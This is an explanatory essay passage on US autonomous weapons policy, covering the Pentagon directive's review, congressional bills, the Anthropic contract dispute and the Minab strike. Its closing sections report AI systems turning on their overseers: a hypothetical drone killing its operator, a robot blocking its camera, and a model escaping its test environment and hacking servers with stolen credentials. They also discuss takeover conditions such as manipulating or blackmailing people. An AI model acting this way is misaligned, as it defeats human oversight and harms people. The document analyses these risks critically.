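Even a properly selected formation may not stay together. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search the area for single tanks, but it is unclear whether a tank they found would still belong to the group the operator chose, or how they would know it had ever been part of that group. The directive does not answer these questions. In the easier case of a homing missile that locks on after launch, it accepts procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The directive therefore accepts some risk that a semi-autonomous weapon will hit a tank nobody selected.

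### What is known about the review in use

The Pentagon did not use the review for most of the directive's first decade. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". As Breaking Defense noted, this could mean that no program had met the conditions, or that any program that did had received a waiver. Before the 2023 reissue, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

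Officials' answers became vaguer just as the new version came out. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that when her campaign's allies asked in January 2023 about past use of the review, Pentagon officials told them they could not comment on specific weapons. That August, an unnamed senior defense expert quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said that the department had started the process, but could not say much more "because it's not unclassified". Starting the process could mean that a particular weapon was under review, or only that officials had begun to apply the new procedures. Spokespeople then declined to add anything and did not explain why.

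The Pentagon could publish how many reviews it has done and how many weapons failed one, even if it has good reasons to hide what a given weapon can do without a person. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and it knows of no reports to the contrary. That reading seems too generous, because three officials could approve such a weapon in secret under the directive, and there is no way to tell from the text whether they have. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, Congress addressed notification when the department grants a waiver.

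### The revision due in September 2026

Trump's June memo gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it is not publicly known whether it missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. The 2023 version remains the latest one available to the public.

The update has to fit the memo's policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a slow, two-stage review is an obvious candidate. But the same policy requires AI to be reliable and controllable. The White House defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop could satisfy that definition, which does not require a person to approve a strike in advance.

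Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. He is probably right about malfunctions, since commanders don't want a missile that attacks their own side. His argument is less reassuring about a weapon that works as designed but leaves more of the choice to the machine. Horowitz thought Congress could help there by putting the human role in decisions to use force into law.

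Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, was more worried about malfunctions. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces depend on bases in other countries, and that a host government might expel them if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An adversary could therefore have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked six questions, including whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and requested answers by June 26. He had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him later that month.

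### Congress and the new command

On June 8, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put the review into law. The defense secretary could then no longer abolish it by reissuing the directive. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with rigorous human oversight. It is stricter than the directive in requiring the first check before prototyping. Approvals would also expire after three years.

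The bill is looser in other respects. The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews, and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding a weapon. The under secretary for policy would no longer take part, leaving the decision with the official in charge of developing new technology. The bill also has an exception for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary could use one after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

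The bill defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into two levels according to how dangerous they would be if they failed, but it doesn't say how much judgment either level requires. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted most of the bill in its draft defense act. Its version would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and would require the system to record how it selected its targets, Liang reported. These requirements would define the phrase better than the bill does, though a person could have all these powers and still not have approved the strike. The committee would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

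The House Armed Services Committee's draft would instead order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover some of the software that CSIS thinks the current definition leaves out.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been preparing to buy and use far more of these systems. It set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and the group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. In April Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would have been under an existing command. By September 30 the plan had grown into a separate four-star command, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*.

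The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Its planners intend to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, Vincent reported, but a new unified command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the planners' memo. Under the 2023 directive, the new commander would have no vote in the senior review and would have to use each weapon as the reviewers had approved. Many of the cheap drones the command is supposed to deliver may never go through that review, if an operator selects their targets or they only defend other vehicles.

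## What critics answered

The best-organized critics of autonomous weapons belong to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups. They never accused the Pentagon of building Skynet, but they want a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Such a weapon needs sensors, software and a warhead, but it doesn't need to be self-aware or even very intelligent, so a promise not to build Skynet doesn't address the campaign's objection.

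### The wrong fear

In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), the arms-control scholar Frank Sauer describes problems with autonomous weapons that could arise even if the machines had no wishes of their own. The machines would operate unsupervised for long periods in open, changing surroundings. Two enemies' systems might react to each other in untested ways, as stock-trading algorithms have done, and turn a crisis into a war. If a machine unlawfully killed civilians, it would be unclear who was to blame, since "a machine cannot be court-martialed". Some ethicists also think it is wrong in itself to let an algorithm decide to kill a person, however accurate the algorithm is.

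The campaign asks for "meaningful human control", a phrase that one of its British members, Article 36, introduced in late 2013. Sauer says this goes further than the Pentagon directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because officials might decide that the appropriate level is sometimes none. He writes that to follow the laws of war, operators already need enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon and the ability to assess its effects. Pressing a button because a screen recommends it would not count as meaningful control. Sauer admits that it is hard to say how much judgment software can take over before control stops being meaningful. The campaign's standard is therefore also vague, although it does require some human control.

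Robert Work answered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in August 2019, at a conference at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. He said it was defining a weapon that fights without human direction or supervision and picks its own targets. "The weapon doesn't exist!" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'*. He doubted that anyone could build it and saw no evidence that the United States would use it. He argued that a ban would take away software that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find the enemy more precisely, and that American troops and civilians would die as a result. He called this "terribly unethical".

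Work described autonomous weapons roughly as the campaign's supporters do. According to Sauer, the campaign wants to ban their development, production and use so that people keep meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, gave Breaking Defense much the same account when she replied to Work. But Work was less accurate about what a ban would cover. Software that points out a tank to a pilot, who then decides whether to attack, is not an autonomous weapon. A treaty might still restrict such software if the pilot lacked the time or information to disagree with it, so Work's worry has some basis.

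Careful treaty drafting could address much of that worry. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who supports a ban but does not belong to the campaign, said Work should propose treaty language that protects the beneficial uses. Russell agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger. He was more afraid of cheap swarming drones, which terrorists or ruthless governments could use for mass slaughter.

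Work's claim that the weapon didn't exist is the weakest part of his reply, although Wareham accepted it at the time and said the campaign wanted to ban such weapons in advance. Just Security points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy attacks equipment, so Work might have said it was not what the campaigners had in mind. But Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an exploding drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

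The campaign is therefore right that the assurance does not address its concern. It has had less success with its proposed remedy, a ban. When Work spoke, no major military power supported a full ban, and China said it would support a ban on using the weapons while reserving the right to build them. The United Nations later set a 2026 target for a treaty, but according to Just Security, governments have not met it, partly because they disagree about definitions. Sauer warned that inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban, because making a weapon fully autonomous may eventually involve "merely flipping a software switch".

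### When a war goes badly

A country that was losing a war would be tempted to flip that switch. Peter Singer, a specialist on the future of war at the think tank New America, gave Rosenberg and Markoff a historical example. In the First World War, Germany practiced unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking civilian ships without first making sure the people on board were safe. This helped draw the United States into the war, and the United States later helped negotiate a treaty against the practice. On December 7, 1941, six hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US military ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines went on to devastate the Japanese merchant fleet.

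Singer wanted people to think about robots as "things we say we wouldn't do now, in a different kind of war." His example casts doubt even on promises that officials made on moral grounds, because many of the Americans who condemned Germany's submarines were presumably sincere.

The best reply is that keeping people in charge may also help win wars. Sauer notes that militaries have their own reason to keep a human in the decision, since autonomous weapons could attack friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. If Work was right that humans and machines fight better together, a losing army would gain nothing by removing the humans. But if human approval mainly slows the army down, it will face great pressure to drop the requirement. Governments have sometimes given up a weapon in advance, as they did with blinding lasers, but Sauer thinks autonomy is more useful to a military than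 those lasers were. Singer's precedent is a good reason not to rely on the promise alone, though it doesn't prove that the promise would fail.

In February 2026 the Pentagon could have written part of its promise into a contract. It was already using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic wanted its contracts to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, defined the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to help improve its reliability, but according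 to Amodei the Pentagon did not accept.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026). He still insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". There is a serious argument for this, since the government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how the country fights. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the department had other suppliers, and Amodei said it was free to choose one that suited it better.

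Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, suggested that the dispute might stem from what each side meant by "autonomous". That seems plausible, because Parnell's wording rules out very little. A missile that searches a valley for its own targets has "human involvement" if someone launches it, even though it selects and engages targets automatically. The Pentagon could approve that missile under its directive without contradicting Parnell, while Anthropic would probably not want Claude used in it.

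The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the full court would probably grant, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

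The Pentagon may have refused only to stop a supplier from setting limits, so its refusal doesn't prove that it secretly wants the weapons. But the refusal kept the option open. The Pentagon has also been looking for ways to field new weapons faster. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible (Turse, 2026, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*). Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, objected that this would "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". If Murphy is right, the limits could weaken long before the United States is losing a war.

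### Approving what a machine chose

Work's 2019 talk also contained one of the best arguments against his own promise of a man in the loop. He imagined software in a Chinese command center warning officers of an imminent American attack and advising them to strike first, and an AI system in nuclear command that would launch when certain parameters were met. He found this "much, much, much more alarming" than any individual weapon, and thought the campaign was focused on the wrong machines.

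In Work's first example, a human still gives the order, but the danger is that the officers trust the software and approve what is in effect its decision. The campaign demanded *meaningful* control for a similar reason, so Work had more in common with the people he called immoral than he seems to have noticed.

Many people now see such a case in the destruction of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported that the American strike killed 157 people and said there were grounds to believe it was a war crime. According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is intelligence and command software that runs on Palantir technology.

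A thousand targets a day is more than 40 an hour, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school, because many teams can work at once and planners may have picked some targets well before the war.

Press accounts of the cause of the strike differ. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly found several contributing causes, including outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline mentions only the AI system. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence,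 Stale Imagery*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He was not reporting the findings of an investigation.

The Pentagon's official findings might settle some of this. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On October 23, EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished.

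The explanations in the press could all be true. Old intelligence could have led Maven to recommend the school, and there may have been too few people left to catch the mistake. Planners working from a paper map could have made the same mistake, so it is too early to say that AI caused the deaths. But if Petraeus is right, a human made the decision, as the officials had promised, and the strike still destroyed a school.

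Defenders of AI targeting can reply, as Work did in 2019, that better software should help people avoid harming civilians. That may well be true when officers use it to check a target more carefully, but it can also help them attack more targets in a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was mainly using these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Other former officials said the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

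The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They also need time to do so, which a commander who puts speed first may not give them. A promise of human approval means little without that time, whatever the Minab investigation finds.

### Losing control

Of these objections, the fear of losing control of a machine is closest to the Terminator films. Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force officer who told the 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator, conceded that it was only a thought experiment. But he said the Air Force would not need to run the simulation "in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome", according to CityView.

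Singer had considered in 2009 what it would take for something like Skynet to seize control of the world. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, set out four conditions:

- the machines have a survival instinct or a will to power;
- they are more intelligent than humans but lack good human qualities such as empathy;
- they can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help;
- humans have no way left to override or control them.

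Hamilton's drone does not meet Singer's first condition. It kills the operator because his refusals prevent it from destroying targets, not to survive or rule. A thought experiment can't show how likely this is, but it suggests that the condition is too strict, since a machine may turn against a person simply because that person obstructs its goal. The warehouse robot that learned to block its camera was a real machine that did something similar, though much less violent.

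The OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 was real too, although it was not a weapon. It got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called this the first incident of its kind. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, cautioned that the Skynet of the films is not imminent.

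The incident bears most directly on Singer's fourth condition, because the test environment was a fail-safe that failed, though that is still far from humans losing every means of control. The incident also makes his doubts about machine intelligence look dated. In 2009 he observed that his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, could not reason its way out from under the sofa. His third condition seems as remote as ever, since military drones still depend on people for fuel and repairs. But a machine that could not repair itself could still start a war, even if it could not rule the world for long.

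Singer himself raised the counterargument that a superintelligent machine might get around all four barriers, for instance by manipulating or blackmailing people. He also said that the military had once asked a robotics firm whether it could design a robot that looked like the "Hunter-Killer" from the *Terminator* films, a request that fits poorly with the later assurances. Singer thought the design would be quite useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

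The officials' best answer is that none of this happened with an American weapon. The directive requires that people can shut down a system that misbehaves, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon is building anything like Skynet. That answer was stronger in 2019, when Jack Shanahan could say Maven's algorithms were "light years" from Skynet. The White House now wants security agencies to have the most advanced AI models without delay, and a model being tested at a leading company has got past its controls.

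Shanahan, now retired, has not changed his mind about the technology's reliability. During the Anthropic dispute, he wrote that no large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in its current form should go into a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the post in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

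He has since sounded less dismissive of the worst case than he did in 2019, when he blamed Hollywood for the idea. In an undated comment on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he was skeptical that AI's current course would lead to human extinction. But he acknowledged that his skepticism "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part" and said the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.
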